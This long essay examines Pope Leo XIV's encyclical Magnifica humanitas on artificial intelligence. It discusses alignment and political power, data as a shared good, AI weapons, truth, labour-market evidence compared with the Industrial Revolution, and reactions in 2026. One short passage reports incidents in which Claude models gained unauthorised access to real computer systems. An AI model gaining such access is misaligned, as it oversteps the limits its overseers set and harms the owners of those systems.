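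Leo's objection therefore concerns a political problem that better engineering cannot solve and could even make worse. A dictator could do much more with an AI system that always followed his instructions than with one that often ignored them. Such a system would be perfectly aligned with its owner's values but would leave everyone else worse off.

Many people who work on alignment already accept part of this. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could all endorse. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about a thousand Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules, and the company trained an experimental model on the result. The experiment showed that more people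 can help choose the values, but all the participants were American, and Anthropic still decided how to use their answers.

But Leo cannot simply want a larger vote. Catholic teaching holds that human dignity doesn't depend on what a majority thinks, and in Chapter Two he discusses human rights as a "supreme value". A worldwide vote might approve rules that treat a small religious or ethnic group badly. His position is most coherent if rights limit what anyone may choose and wide participation settles the rest. People would still argue about which rights exist. A critic could also point out that the Church does not choose its own doctrine by vote, although Catholics would answer that bishops hand doctrine on rather than choose it.

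Leo says that alignment is not enough, which is compatible with thinking it necessary. Some safety researchers would still object that the technical problem is more urgent, because it doesn't matter who chooses the values if nobody can make a powerful system follow them. That problem had not been solved when the encyclical appeared. On 30 July 2026, according to a notice on its website, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In practice, the technical problem also overlaps with the question of who chooses the values, because the same companies choose a model's values and decide how much testing it needs.

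### Data as a shared good

In no. 108, Leo XIV treats data as a shared good. This extends the universal destination of goods from land and factories to the information that AI systems learn from.

The case for sharing is in some ways stronger for data than for land. If two farmers want the same field, one has to go without, but any number of researchers can use the same weather records. People also produce much of this data together. Olah said models grow from "an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech", which is close to John Paul II's picture of a workbench that each generation inherits. On that view, a company that trains a model on millions of people's writing owes something to others besides its shareholders.

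It is harder to say what the company owes. One person's contribution is worth almost nothing alone, so she has no power to bargain, much like the isolated workers of 1891. A group could bargain for her, as a union does, or a government could tax the profits. Privacy also limits how data can be shared, a problem that does not arise with land. A patient may want her medical records to help others with her illness without wanting strangers to read them, so a shared good cannot always mean open access.

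Sharing data alone would also do little to reduce the concentration of power that worries Leo. The most advanced models require huge numbers of expensive chips as well as data, so a university could not afford to train one even if it received all the data it needed.

### Disarming AI and limiting weapons

The encyclical's best-known demand is that people "disarm" AI (no. 110). At the presentation, Leo XIV explained that this meant freeing AI from the kinds of thinking that make it "an instrument of domination, exclusion and death". He therefore means more than removing AI from weapons. The word would also apply to a lending program that excludes poor neighbourhoods or a government that uses AI to silence its opponents. He had used it in this wider sense a few days after his election, when he asked journalists to disarm their words, and a section of the encyclical's Chapter Five is titled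 "The need to disarm words".

The image of disarming AI is easier to apply to some cases than to others. We can say fairly exactly what it would mean to disarm a drone, but it is much less clear when a lending program counts as disarmed, since every lender has to refuse some applicants.

Leo discusses actual weapons in Chapter Five, "The culture of power and the civilization of love". Paul VI introduced the phrase "civilization of love" in 1970 to describe a society built on justice and care for others. The section on weapons and AI comes after sections on the normalisation of war and on force without limits, and before one on the crisis of multilateralism, the system in which states settle problems through shared rules and institutions. This order suggests that Leo sees AI weapons as part of a wider willingness to use force.

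Francis's objection to letting a machine choose to kill is a strong argument against fully autonomous weapons, but it does not cover every dangerous use of AI in war. If an army's officer approved a thousand computer-proposed targets a day, a human would formally make every decision, but the attacks could still be reckless. Leo's concern with a culture of power also applies to that army.

Leo also criticises "a supposed political realism" and recommends "a healthy realism" instead. Realists usually argue that a country that gives up AI weapons will be at the mercy of one that keeps them. Checking whether a rival has kept a promise to give them up is also unusually hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update might be enough to turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one.

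Agreement can still be worthwhile despite these difficulties. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had widely used them. But those lasers had limited military value, whereas a weapon could decide a battle if it reacted faster than any human operator. Leo includes a section on the need for diplomacy and multilateralism, which makes sense because no country can solve this problem alone. However, his remedy therefore depends on the institutions that he describes as being in crisis.

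### Truth, schools and freedom

Chapter Four begins with truth as a common good, which means that people share its benefits and also the damage when it fails. A forged video of a politician deceives those who believe it. Once forgeries are common, they also harm people who were never deceived, because a politician caught on a real video can claim it is fake. Leo connects truth with democracy in the same chapter, and voters can't hold anyone to account if they can't agree on what happened.

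He proposes "an ecology of communication", which compares lies to pollution. The comparison fits because one careless post does little damage but millions do a lot. It also suggests a division of responsibility. We ask households not to litter but make laws for factories, and a platform that recommends posts to a billion people is more like a factory.

Leo also calls for an educational alliance, with schools in a central role. At their best, schools can teach pupils to check a source and to notice when a message is meant to make them angry, but this takes years, and schools don't reach most adults. A lesson in critical thinking would not help much against a convincing forgery that appears the night before an election.

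In the last part of the chapter, Leo discusses dependence and control together under the title "Dependencies and societal control". Dependence can make people easier to control. If a woman needs one company's app to find work, borrow money and keep in touch with her family, that company can change her behaviour by threatening to close her account, and so can a government that gives the company orders. Even without such a threat, she may be careful about what she writes. In his closing remarks at the presentation, Parolin said that people must learn to use powerful tools without letting the tools dominate them. She would find that hard to do alone, and a law that let her move her account and contacts to a competitor might help her more than advice would.

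Leo also writes about "new forms of slavery", a term that is literally correct in some cases. Criminal gangs in Southeast Asia hold trafficked people in guarded compounds and force them to defraud strangers online. In 2023 the UN's human rights office estimated that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar might be held this way. Someone who can't stop looking at a phone may be very unhappy, but is enslaved only metaphorically and needs a remedy other than rescue by the police.

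### What Leo takes from the Commission

The encyclical draws most clearly on *Quo vadis, humanitas?* in no. 118, where Leo XIV quotes no. 3 of the Commission's introduction. The quotation appears in Chapter Three, which also discusses transhumanism and posthumanism. Leo calls these two movements "underlying narratives", and they interest him partly because they can influence the people who build AI. An engineer who sees the human body as something to be improved on may design different products from one who does not.

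Leo's reply to these movements is close to the Commission's. According to the Dicastery, Fernández told the audience that the encyclical presents limitation as part of what makes us persons, not as a defect to eliminate. He added that Christianity has its own call to go beyond ourselves, towards the humanity that God dreams of. Leo titles this part of the argument "The authentic 'more than human'", and it describes what the Commission calls divinisation. As the Commission's president, Fernández knew both texts well. But the idea is much older than either text, and the resemblance alone does not show that Leo took it from the Commission.

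Like the Commission's argument, the encyclical's argument for valuing people with their limits doesn't settle which limits doctors should remove. Popes accept the removal of some, such as smallpox.

Leo's additions mostly concern institutions. The Commission asked whether rich people might use technology to form a separate class, but it said little about who owns the technology, what governments should regulate or how countries could agree on rules for weapons. Leo gives whole sections to these subjects. He also places them within social doctrine and applies principles such as subsidiarity, which grew out of disputes about the state and the economy, to AI companies.

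Leo leaves much of the detailed account of the human being to the earlier study. None of his five chapters has a section on vocation, how people form an identity, disability or the difference between man and woman, all of which the Commission discusses at length. In the case of the law student who wants a memory implant, the Commission's study is more useful for thinking about her reasons for wanting it, and the encyclical for thinking about the company that sells it and the government that has to decide whether law firms can demand it.

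## Work in 1891 and 2026: how far the comparison holds

Leo XIV first compared AI to the Industrial Revolution in May 2025, in a single sentence. A year later he devoted nos. 148–169 of *Magnifica humanitas* to work, so readers can now compare his advice with Leo XIII's. Whether the Industrial Revolution is a good guide to how AI will affect workers is a separate question, mostly for economists.

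### The two encyclicals on labour

Leo XIV repeats much of earlier teaching. Barrows (2026), in *The Economics of Magnifica Humanitas*, an article for the free-market Acton Institute, notes the familiar points that work helps people grow, that unemployment harms them, and that unions and other associations have an important role. The two popes' main positions compare as follows.

| Subject | Leo XIII in 1891 | Leo XIV in 2026 |
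|---|---|---|
| Wages | Pay must support a thrifty worker, whatever he agreed to (no. 45) | Fair pay, as part of an economy that values dignity |
| Unions | A natural right to associate (no. 51); laws that prevent strikes by removing their causes (no. 39) | Unions, and a say for workers in decisions about production |
| Property | Inviolable (no. 15), but the law should help more people become owners (no. 46) | Data, algorithms, patents and platforms as new forms of power that should serve everyone |
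| The state | Steps in only as far as the harm requires (no. 36) | Acts before the disruption becomes severe |
| Unemployment | Barely mentioned, though associations should help members find steady work (no. 58) | A central concern, with job protection as the general rule |

The last row shows the biggest change. Leo XIII's rule on wages protects a man whose job pays too little. But a translator whose clients have switched to software has no employer to owe her a just wage. John Paul II partly filled this gap in 1981, when he made governments and other institutions responsible for unemployment too.

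The two popes also differ in tone about tax. Leo XIII mentioned it mainly as a danger and wrote that a state would be "unjust and cruel" if it took more than was fair from private owners (no. 47). Leo XIV wants people with greater resources to pay more and the weakest to pay less, according to a critical commentary from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre (Abbott, 2026, *Markets, AI, and Human Flourishing*). These positions are compatible, since Leo XIII did not define a fair tax and few countries had a progressive income tax in 1891.

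### Leo XIV's remedies

As a general rule, Leo XIV wants society to protect jobs. He also wants employers to meet social criteria each time they introduce automation. A bank planning to replace its call-centre staff with an AI model, for example, would have to consider what would happen to them as well as how much it would save. Abbott lists other proposals, including government support for retraining and company accounts that measure the quality and dignity of work.

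Leo XIV wants measures of progress that go beyond gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. GDP can rise in a year when most people's wages fall, because it does not record who receives the income. It also does not show whether jobs have become duller or more closely supervised.

In no. 155 Leo XIV admits that the older instruments are no longer enough, but most of his own remedies are fairly old too. Governments have paid for retraining and taxed the rich at higher rates for generations. The idea of checking each new technology also has precedents. Since 1972, German works councils (elected bodies of employees) have had a say in whether employers install equipment that monitors staff. An article on the website Catholic Stand calls his principles "true and necessary" but criticizes them as "the categories of 1891 and 1981".

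That complaint is serious only if AI differs from earlier machines in a way that makes the old remedies fail. Otherwise, governments can reuse the remedies that worked before, if they know which ones did.

### Wages in the British Industrial Revolution

The best-known evidence that workers waited a long time to benefit from industrialisation comes from *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). The economic historian Robert Allen compared output per worker in Britain with the real wage, meaning what a wage could buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent and the real wage by only 12 per cent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent. Allen named the first period after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as that period was ending.

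In Allen's explanation, new technology increased the demand for capital, such as machines and factories, so the profit rate rose from about 10 per cent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 per cent in the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved part of these profits and invested them. Once there was as much capital as the new technology required, wages began to rise along with output. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent to about half and did not recover fully until around 1900.

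The economic historian Nicholas Crafts disputed much of this in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2020). He recalculated the growth in output per worker between 1780 and 1840 as 39 per cent, even by Allen's method. He also pointed out that Allen's own wage series gives an increase of 18 per cent, not 12.

His more important objection is that Allen adjusted wages for the cost of what workers bought. That is the right way to measure their standard of living, but measuring labour's share of national income requires adjusting wages for the prices of what the country produced, and British manufactures were becoming much cheaper. Suppose a mill pays the same wage for ten years while the price of its cloth halves. If bread costs the same as before, the worker is no better off, but the mill has to sell twice as much cloth to pay him.

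With better price data, Crafts found that labour's share rose slightly, from about 56 per cent in 1800 to 60 per cent in 1860. Profits also grew, at the expense of landowners. He thinks living standards improved slowly because productivity grew slowly, as steam power had little effect on the economy before 1830. The population was also growing fast enough that, in earlier centuries, wages would have fallen by about a quarter. He concludes that economists who want a historical precedent for their fears about AI "must look elsewhere".

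Other estimates are more optimistic still. In *Unreal Wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) studied people hired by the year, because nobody knows how many days a year day-labourers worked. According to Crafts, their figures imply that real earnings rose by 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840, compared with 46.5 per cent for those of the historian Gregory Clark. Neither Allen nor Crafts accepts Clark's wage series, and Crafts sees no good reason to prefer Humphries and Weisdorf's.

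ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, an article from a technology think tank in Washington, calls the story of workers' long wait for higher pay "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong". The story is contested, but "simply wrong" is too strong, because even in Crafts's figures output per worker grew 1.6 times as much as workers' real earnings between 1770 and 1840. Averages also don't show the losses of the worst-hit workers, such as handloom weavers, whose earnings collapsed as power looms spread.

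The dispute matters for policy. If Allen is right, a very productive technology can make owners rich for two generations before most workers gain much. If Crafts is right, Britain's problem was that technology improved too slowly, and faster progress would have helped.

On either account, British wages had been rising for decades by the time Leo XIII published *Rerum novarum*. The pause in wage growth was over before he became pope, so he cannot have ended it, and in Allen's model investment ended it, not unions or labour laws. But Leo XIII also wanted Sunday rest and limits on child labour and working hours, and higher pay would not have secured all of these without laws or unions. He was also writing for the whole Church, including countries that had hardly begun to industrialise.

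### A century against three and a half years

Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine and James Watt his improved steam engine in 1769, 122 years before *Rerum novarum*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about three and a half years before *Magnifica humanitas*. The contrast depends partly on the starting point. Businesses have used computers since the 1950s, and John Paul II was already writing about automation in 1981. But even measured from the first office computers, Leo XIV's encyclical came much sooner than Leo XIII's.

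Leo XIII could draw on decades of factory laws, strikes and Catholic congresses, and he knew what industrial work did to people because millions had done it. Leo XIV is responding at an earlier stage, so he has to rely much more on forecasts, which differ enormously. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) quotes two of them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade.

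A pope who waited for good evidence would be too late to help if Amodei is right. If Acemoglu is right, strict job protection might discourage firms from hiring in order to solve a problem that hardly exists. Retraining is safer because it has some value in either case.

### Jobs since ChatGPT

The most detailed American evidence is about young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 million to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks AI could affect, and tracked employment in each group by age.

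The economists found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent after November 2022, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by 10 per cent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three. A year earlier this gap was 15 per cent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

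The gap grew because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, such as writing code. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with work they still do themselves. Base pay hardly changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused this. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT.

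Other researchers have proposed different causes for the decline in junior hiring. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a survey of the research, cites a study by Lambert and Schindler in which remote work explains the decline. *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, cites another study in which job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, too early for ChatGPT to have started the decline. High interest rates are another possible cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they allow for remote work or leave out technology firms.

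The best evidence that AI has had little effect comes from Denmark. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI could easily affect, such as accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived. The average difference in earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out an effect larger than 2 per cent.

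They also found that young Danes were losing ground in exposed occupations, as in America, but no more so at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at others. This makes it harder to blame AI, although AI may also affect firms that don't use it. An accountancy firm might take on fewer trainees because its clients now do the simple work themselves with a chatbot, or because it expects to automate that work soon. The Stanford survey describes an American study in which junior employment fell at firms that adopted AI while senior employment hardly changed. That seems to conflict with the Danish finding, but some American studies infer adoption from job advertisements, which may measure something different from what Danish workers reported.

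Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* describes how economists at Yale and Brookings measured changes in the mix of occupations across the American workforce in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. They reasoned that mass automation would leave fewer people in the jobs most at risk, but they found the mix stable. Fortune (2026) quoted their later judgment that anxiety about AI's effect on the job market "remains largely speculative", and noted that Amazon blamed bureaucracy, not AI, for more than 30,000 job cuts since October 2025.

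These results conflict less than they seem to. If firms keep their experienced programmers but stop hiring graduates, the mix of occupations may barely change for years, even though graduates will find it much harder to get a first job. The monthly survey that the Yale economists used is also too small to measure narrow age groups reliably. SIEPR, a policy research institute at Stanford, reports that other studies in the United States and Britain have also found fewer young people entering jobs exposed to AI.

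Monthly figures are noisier. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) from Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, put the gap in job advertisements between the occupations most and least exposed to AI at 29 per cent in September 2026, down from 40 per cent in July.

The effects on output are also smaller than the excitement about AI might suggest. In controlled experiments, people often do particular tasks much faster with AI. But *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), the earlier version of their study, found that users saved only about 3 per cent of their working time on average, and that most spent the saved time on other tasks. The study's records end in December 2024, before companies widely used AI agents that can work through a long task alone, so later data may look different.

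On this evidence, AI had not caused mass unemployment by the middle of 2026. It had probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, though nobody knows by how much. Concern about people at the edge of the labour market therefore has much better support than the claim that AI was already destroying work in general.

### Mental work, speed and ownership

Most machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced muscle or manual skill. As factories and farms needed fewer hands, many people eventually found work in offices, shops and schools, where machines could do little. AI can do some of that work. Brookings' *The unexpected visionary*, an article on Pope Francis and work, reports that AI is likely to have the most effect in law, business, finance and creative fields. It also warns that AI could replace clerical workers in rich countries, many of them women without degrees, and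 call-centre staff in India and the Philippines.

Clerks could still move into work that needs manual skill or a human presence, such as plumbing or nursing. But a fifty-year-old insurance clerk may be unwilling or unable to become a plumber, and these jobs are safe only as long as robots remain bad at them.

AI is also spreading faster than steam did, which matters because a slow change lets older workers retire while younger ones train for something else. Humlum and Vestergaard note that workers have taken up AI chatbots more quickly than any earlier technology. Steam took some sixty years after Watt's patent to matter much to the British economy. A factory owner had to buy an engine and put up a building for it, while an office worker can start using a chatbot in a minute. But widespread use of chatbots has not yet changed wages, and firms may take years to reorganise around the technology.

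Concentrated ownership is less new, since Leo XIII complained in no. 3 of *Rerum Novarum* that a small number of very rich men controlled the hiring of labour. But the companies that own the most advanced AI models usually don't employ the people whose work the models do. If a law firm replaces its junior staff with a model, part of what it used to pay them goes to the model's supplier, perhaps in another country. A union can bargain with the law firm, but the supplier has no reason to negotiate.

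### The power to strike

Leo XIII based much of his hope for peace between the classes on the claim that "capital cannot do without labor, nor labor without capital" (no. 19). Capital's dependence on labor is also why strikes work. When weavers walked out, the looms stopped and the owner lost money every day. If an AI system could do the strikers' work, the owner would lose much less, and the threat of a strike would be much weaker.

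This has not happened in most jobs, and unions can act before it does. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, Hollywood screenwriters won a contract that bars studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. They succeeded because the studios still needed them. Workers whom a company can already replace have less bargaining power, so the best time to negotiate about AI may be before it can do the job well. This also supports Leo XIV's wish to give workers a say each time automation is introduced.

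Another weakness of unions is that they represent people who have jobs, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll figures concern young people who were never hired. A union might even protect its members by agreeing that the firm will take on fewer trainees.

### Whether new jobs will appear

Many economists expect AI to create work as well as destroy it. Crafts summarises a model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo in which a new technology first displaces workers from some tasks. Higher productivity then makes goods cheaper and people richer, so they buy more and firms need more workers. New tasks also appear in which people have an advantage over machines. In the model, wages can still grow more slowly than output, and the adjustment can be slow.

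Some early evidence of new tasks comes from Denmark, where about 8 per cent of chatbot users reported entirely new tasks even when their employer did nothing to promote chatbots, and about 17 per cent did when their employer encouraged their use. These tasks involved drafting material, checking the AI's output and writing rules for using it. Chatbot users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other workers. That is encouraging for retraining, although people who change occupation successfully may already be unusually able or ambitious.

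The argument that this time will be different starts from those new tasks. In the past, people did most of them because machines could not learn them. An AI system that can learn to draft a report may also learn to check one, and it could take over new tasks soon after they appear.

Economists sometimes cite comparative advantage in reply. Even if AI were better than people at everything, there would not be enough of it to do everything, so people could still do the tasks where its lead was smallest. The reasoning is sound, but it shows only that people would have something to do, not that it would pay enough to live on. Working horses are the usual cautionary example. For decades after the railways came, there was more work for horses because goods still had to get to and from the stations. Then lorries took over that work, and few horses did enough to cover the cost of keeping them.

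Unlike horses, people can vote and own property, so Leo XIII's wish for more people to become owners may still be sound. He was thinking of land. But if more income goes to the owners of AI and less to workers, shares in AI companies would help a family more than land would. John Paul II supported shares for employees, though that helps only people who have jobs. A public fund would reach everyone. Alaska has had one since the 1970s, originally funded by oil, and it pays residents a yearly dividend. A dividend could replace some lost income but not the growth and fellowship that the popes find in work, so Leo XIV would still have reason to protect jobs.

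### Free-market objections to the remedies

Catholic teaching on labour has long had critics who share its aims but doubt its methods. Abbott says Leo XIV sees the workers whom machines replace but gives too little weight to slower benefits, such as cheaper goods, safer work and new businesses. Abbott thinks the poor may gain most from AI because it could give them affordable tutoring, translation and legal information.

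He may well be right about tutoring. But cheap services are of limited use to someone who has lost her wages and still has to pay rent. The slowness Abbott concedes is the main problem, since a weaver in 1810 got nothing from the higher wages of 1870.

His best objection is that rules meant to protect workers can shut out everyone else. If dismissing people is expensive, firms hire more cautiously, and those they turn away are likely to be young, poor or without qualifications. This is a strong point against job protection as a general rule, because the people AI seems to be hurting so far are those looking for a first job. A law against layoffs would do little for them and might make things worse.

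Denmark's labour policy is a partial answer. Humlum and Vestergaard describe the country's labour market as very flexible, with low hiring and firing costs. Danish governments combine this with generous unemployment benefits and heavy spending on retraining, so they protect workers more than particular jobs. This approach could achieve much of Leo XIV's goal, but he would have to relax his general rule. Governments could also pay firms to take on apprentices, which would make hiring young people cheaper.

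On tax, Abbott cites research that inventors and firms respond to incentives, and he warns that high taxes could mean fewer new companies and slower wage growth. Allen's history partly supports him, since profits paid for the investment that eventually raised British wages. But Abbott accepts that some taxation is necessary, and the present system isn't neutral. In many countries an employer pays social security contributions for a clerk and none for the software that replaces her. Moving some of that burden from wages to profits would make it cheaper to keep the clerk, but it might also discourage some useful investment.

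Abbott also expects regulation to help the largest AI companies, which can afford lawyers and compliance staff that new firms cannot. He adds that politicians and officials have their own interests, and that companies may capture the bodies meant to supervise them. Leo XIV can't easily dismiss these objections, because he too is worried about the power of a few firms. Lighter duties for small developers would help with the first problem. The second is a reason to design public bodies carefully, but it also applies to doing nothing, since powerful companies can lobby against rules.

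ITIF's *Vatican's AI Monopolies Talk Risks Encouraging Bad Tech Policy* (2026) invokes the Church's own principle of subsidiarity, that higher authorities should leave alone what lower ones can manage, and asks why markets under ordinary law, or national rules suited to each problem, should be expected to fail. Leo XIV's answer is that society can no longer depend "solely" on the market's invisible hand. The word "solely" makes this hard to dispute but not very informative, since no modern government relies on markets alone. Subsidiarity also allows a higher authority to act when a lower one can't, and a town whose largest employer automates its offices can hardly retrain everyone by itself. Whether the town needs help from a national government or an international body depends on the problem, but national governments seem well able to handle most retraining.

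Not all free-market Catholics object. Barrows welcomes the encyclical and agrees that economists should not treat workers as just another resource. He finds AI very helpful in his own work, but thinks it can't replace the wisdom and empathy that colleagues bring to an office. That gives employers a reason to value their staff, but it may not save jobs. An employer who has to cut costs may decide to do without the empathy, and many customers would accept a less sympathetic service if it were cheaper.

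## How Catholics, companies and governments responded in 2026

The encyclical *Magnifica humanitas* drew far more attention than *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, the study it quotes. When the International Theological Commission published the study in March, most of the commentary came from Catholic news sites and magazines, and the general press mainly reported its warning about "social control". In May, Leo XIV's post on X about the encyclical passed 21 million views within days, according to New Lines Magazine. The vice president of the United States and newspapers that seldom discuss theology also gave their opinions of it.

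The encyclical probably drew more attention than "Quo vadis, humanitas?" because of its author, Leo XIV, who also presented it in person beside a founder of a leading AI company. Few people could name a member of the Commission, which wrote its study for readers with some knowledge of theology and published it first in Italian and Spanish. Length doesn't explain the difference, since the encyclical is about 50% longer than the study.

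Some of the enthusiasm came from outside the Church. Fortune (2026) quoted a popular post that read "Love my woke pope (I'm not even Catholic)", and suggested that young people especially felt few leaders took the effects of AI seriously. But view counts include people who scrolled past a post or disliked it, so only a proper survey could show how many people agreed with Leo.

The press disagreed about how radical the encyclical was. The New York Times called it "disappointingly mild", while Forbes warned its readers of "moral, social collapse". Cusack, who collected these verdicts in *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age* (2026), thinks readers found in it the dangers they already feared. The Next Web's *Pope Leo's first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* said financial and political centres were studying it as an analysis of how to regulate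 technology. The writer Susannah Black Roberts expected people to remember it as "Silicon Valley technocracy and AI bad", just as they had reduced *Rerum novarum* to a complaint about unregulated capitalism.

### Catholic and Jewish commentators

National Catholic Register's *A Hopeful Document* (2026) reported that many Catholics who work on AI were pleased with the encyclical and valued its use of established principles such as subsidiarity. In the journal The New Digest, the academics René Tapia and Asanga Welikala argued that the encyclical is mainly about authority and dependence, because "AI changes the structure of power". The philosopher Joshua Hochschild, quoted in Religion Watch's *Catholicism's global reach and universalist message suited to AI challenges?*, thought Leo was trying to confirm social teaching as part of the Church's mission. Participants in the same symposium as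 Hochschild expected Leo's questions about just-war teaching, the traditional rules on when and how a country may fight, to remain contentious.

The Catholic critics wanted different things. Raymond Arroyo, a host on the Catholic network EWTN, complained that the encyclical seldom mentions sin. Matthew Walther, who edits the Catholic magazine The Lamp, wrote in The New York Times that AI is "unambiguously evil" and that Christians should resist it outright.

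Both criticisms appear in *The Grand Humbling*, published by Letters from Leo, a newsletter that openly supports the pope. *The Grand Humbling* replies that Leo shares Walther's diagnosis and differs only on tactics. This understates the disagreement, because Leo calls AI a valuable tool and so does not consider it evil in itself.

Yuval Levin, a Jewish scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, criticized the encyclical more sympathetically in The New Atlantis. He accepted it as a powerful Christian intervention but objected that Leo had mostly defined AI by what it is not and had said little about the breakthrough in language that made it possible. He also thought Leo had hinted at idolatry without naming the idol. Levin has a point about language. Jews and Christians believe God created the world by speaking, so a machine that speaks fluently ought to interest them.

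### Politicians and investors

American officials were divided. JD Vance, the vice president and a Catholic, called the encyclical "very profound" and agreed that new weapons require changes to just-war doctrine. Doug Burgum, the interior secretary, told Fox Business he hadn't known that "tech editorializing was part of the role of being Pope", and defended data centres as good for humanity. Neither official committed the government to anything. The European Union's foreign affairs department praised the encyclical's defence of authentic art and culture.

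David Sacks, a technology investor who had been the White House's chief adviser on AI, raised the most substantial political objection. According to Tech Brew, he gave lukewarm support to Leo's concern about domination but argued that governments with sweeping powers over AI could use those powers for censorship and surveillance. Letters from Leo points out that Sacks invests in the kind of companies that new rules would affect, which is a good reason to examine his argument carefully but doesn't show that he is wrong.

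A law that makes companies test their models and publish the results gives officials much less power than a law that lets officials decide what a model may say. Leo also worries about societal control, so he has his own reasons to prefer testing and disclosure rules.

Technology executives mostly kept quiet. Jack Dorsey, the founder of Twitter, shared the full text of the encyclical and answered one excerpt with "yes". Blake Scholl, who runs a company developing a supersonic airliner, called the encyclical a "bad take". Letters from Leo found no response from the heads of Google, Meta or xAI, and concluded that they were waiting for the pope's influence to fade. They may have been, but they could also have had more ordinary reasons for not commenting.

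Cusack's survey quotes newspapers, academics, an archbishop and several people on X, but no trade unions. Leo had given unions a larger role in his remedies than he gave any of those quoted.

### Whether the Church is competent to judge AI

Burgum's joke implies that a pope should not judge technology. But his own claim that data centres are good for humanity is also a moral judgment, and running the Interior Department gives him no special authority to make it. Leo had already said at the presentation that the Church has no technical answers.

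The commentator Matt Yglesias criticized what he called Leo's "superstitious mind/body dualism" but thought the pope was raising good points about some of the risks of AI. A non-believer can reasonably read the encyclical this way, since someone can worry about who controls AI without holding any view about the soul.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan and later left the government, thought the Church was neglecting the subject it knows best. He expects machines to surpass people at the kinds of thinking people value most, which he called "a kind of grand humbling for humanity". He thought Leo avoided this prospect by insisting that AI cannot "really" do various things, and then took on the "awkward role of the European technocratic regulatory advocate". Ball wanted Leo to explain where human meaning comes from when machines can think.

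Field (2026), in *The Pope isn't AGI-pilled*, also noticed that the encyclical does not mention superintelligent AI, though she thought there were good reasons to leave it out. ("AGI-pilled" means convinced that AGI is coming soon.) Avoiding forecasts keeps the pope from making wrong ones, but Ball's question will matter to many people who have no interest in regulation.

The Commission's study, which describes dignity as a gift, is closer to what Ball asked for. Few people outside the Church read it, so its answer played little part in the public debate.

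### Whether slowing down would hurt the poor

Fortune (2026) reported that Leo asked developers and the politicians who regulate them to slow down and reflect. Tech Brew understood him to be asking for slower development only if the risks demand it. In July, Vatican City State's delegation said at a UN forum in Geneva that prudence "may require a slower pace when adopting AI" and that this did not mean opposing progress (Vatican City State's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Is Never Purely a Technical Matter* (2026)).

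The investor Marc Andreessen has long argued that delaying AI leads to deaths. According to Fortune, his 2023 manifesto also described "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as parts of a demoralisation campaign by "enemies". A milder version of his argument deserves more attention, which is that delay would hurt the poor most if they stand to gain most from cheap AI, as Abbott thinks they may.

Leo stressed the opposite danger in August, when he told Catholic legislators that algorithms were creating a new form of domination and that AI risked becoming a tool of "economic colonialism" (Gioino, 2026, in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*). The phrase would fit a country that supplies data and cheap labour for AI but has to buy the finished product from abroad.

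The effects of slowing AI depend largely on what is slowed. A six-month delay while a welfare office checks whether a program wrongly refuses benefits protects poor applicants. At a rural clinic with no doctor, the same delay may leave patients without a diagnosis. If only the development of more powerful models were paused, clinics could keep using the existing ones.

For many of the poorest people, lack of internet access is a bigger obstacle than the pace of AI research. The UN's telecommunication agency said in July that 2.2 billion people were still offline, according to Christus Liberat's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026* (2026). Neither a new model nor a pause in research would do much for a village with no connection. The Vatican delegation's advice about adoption is therefore easier to defend than a general call to slow down, provided officials also count the people harmed by waiting.

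### What companies gain from standing beside the pope

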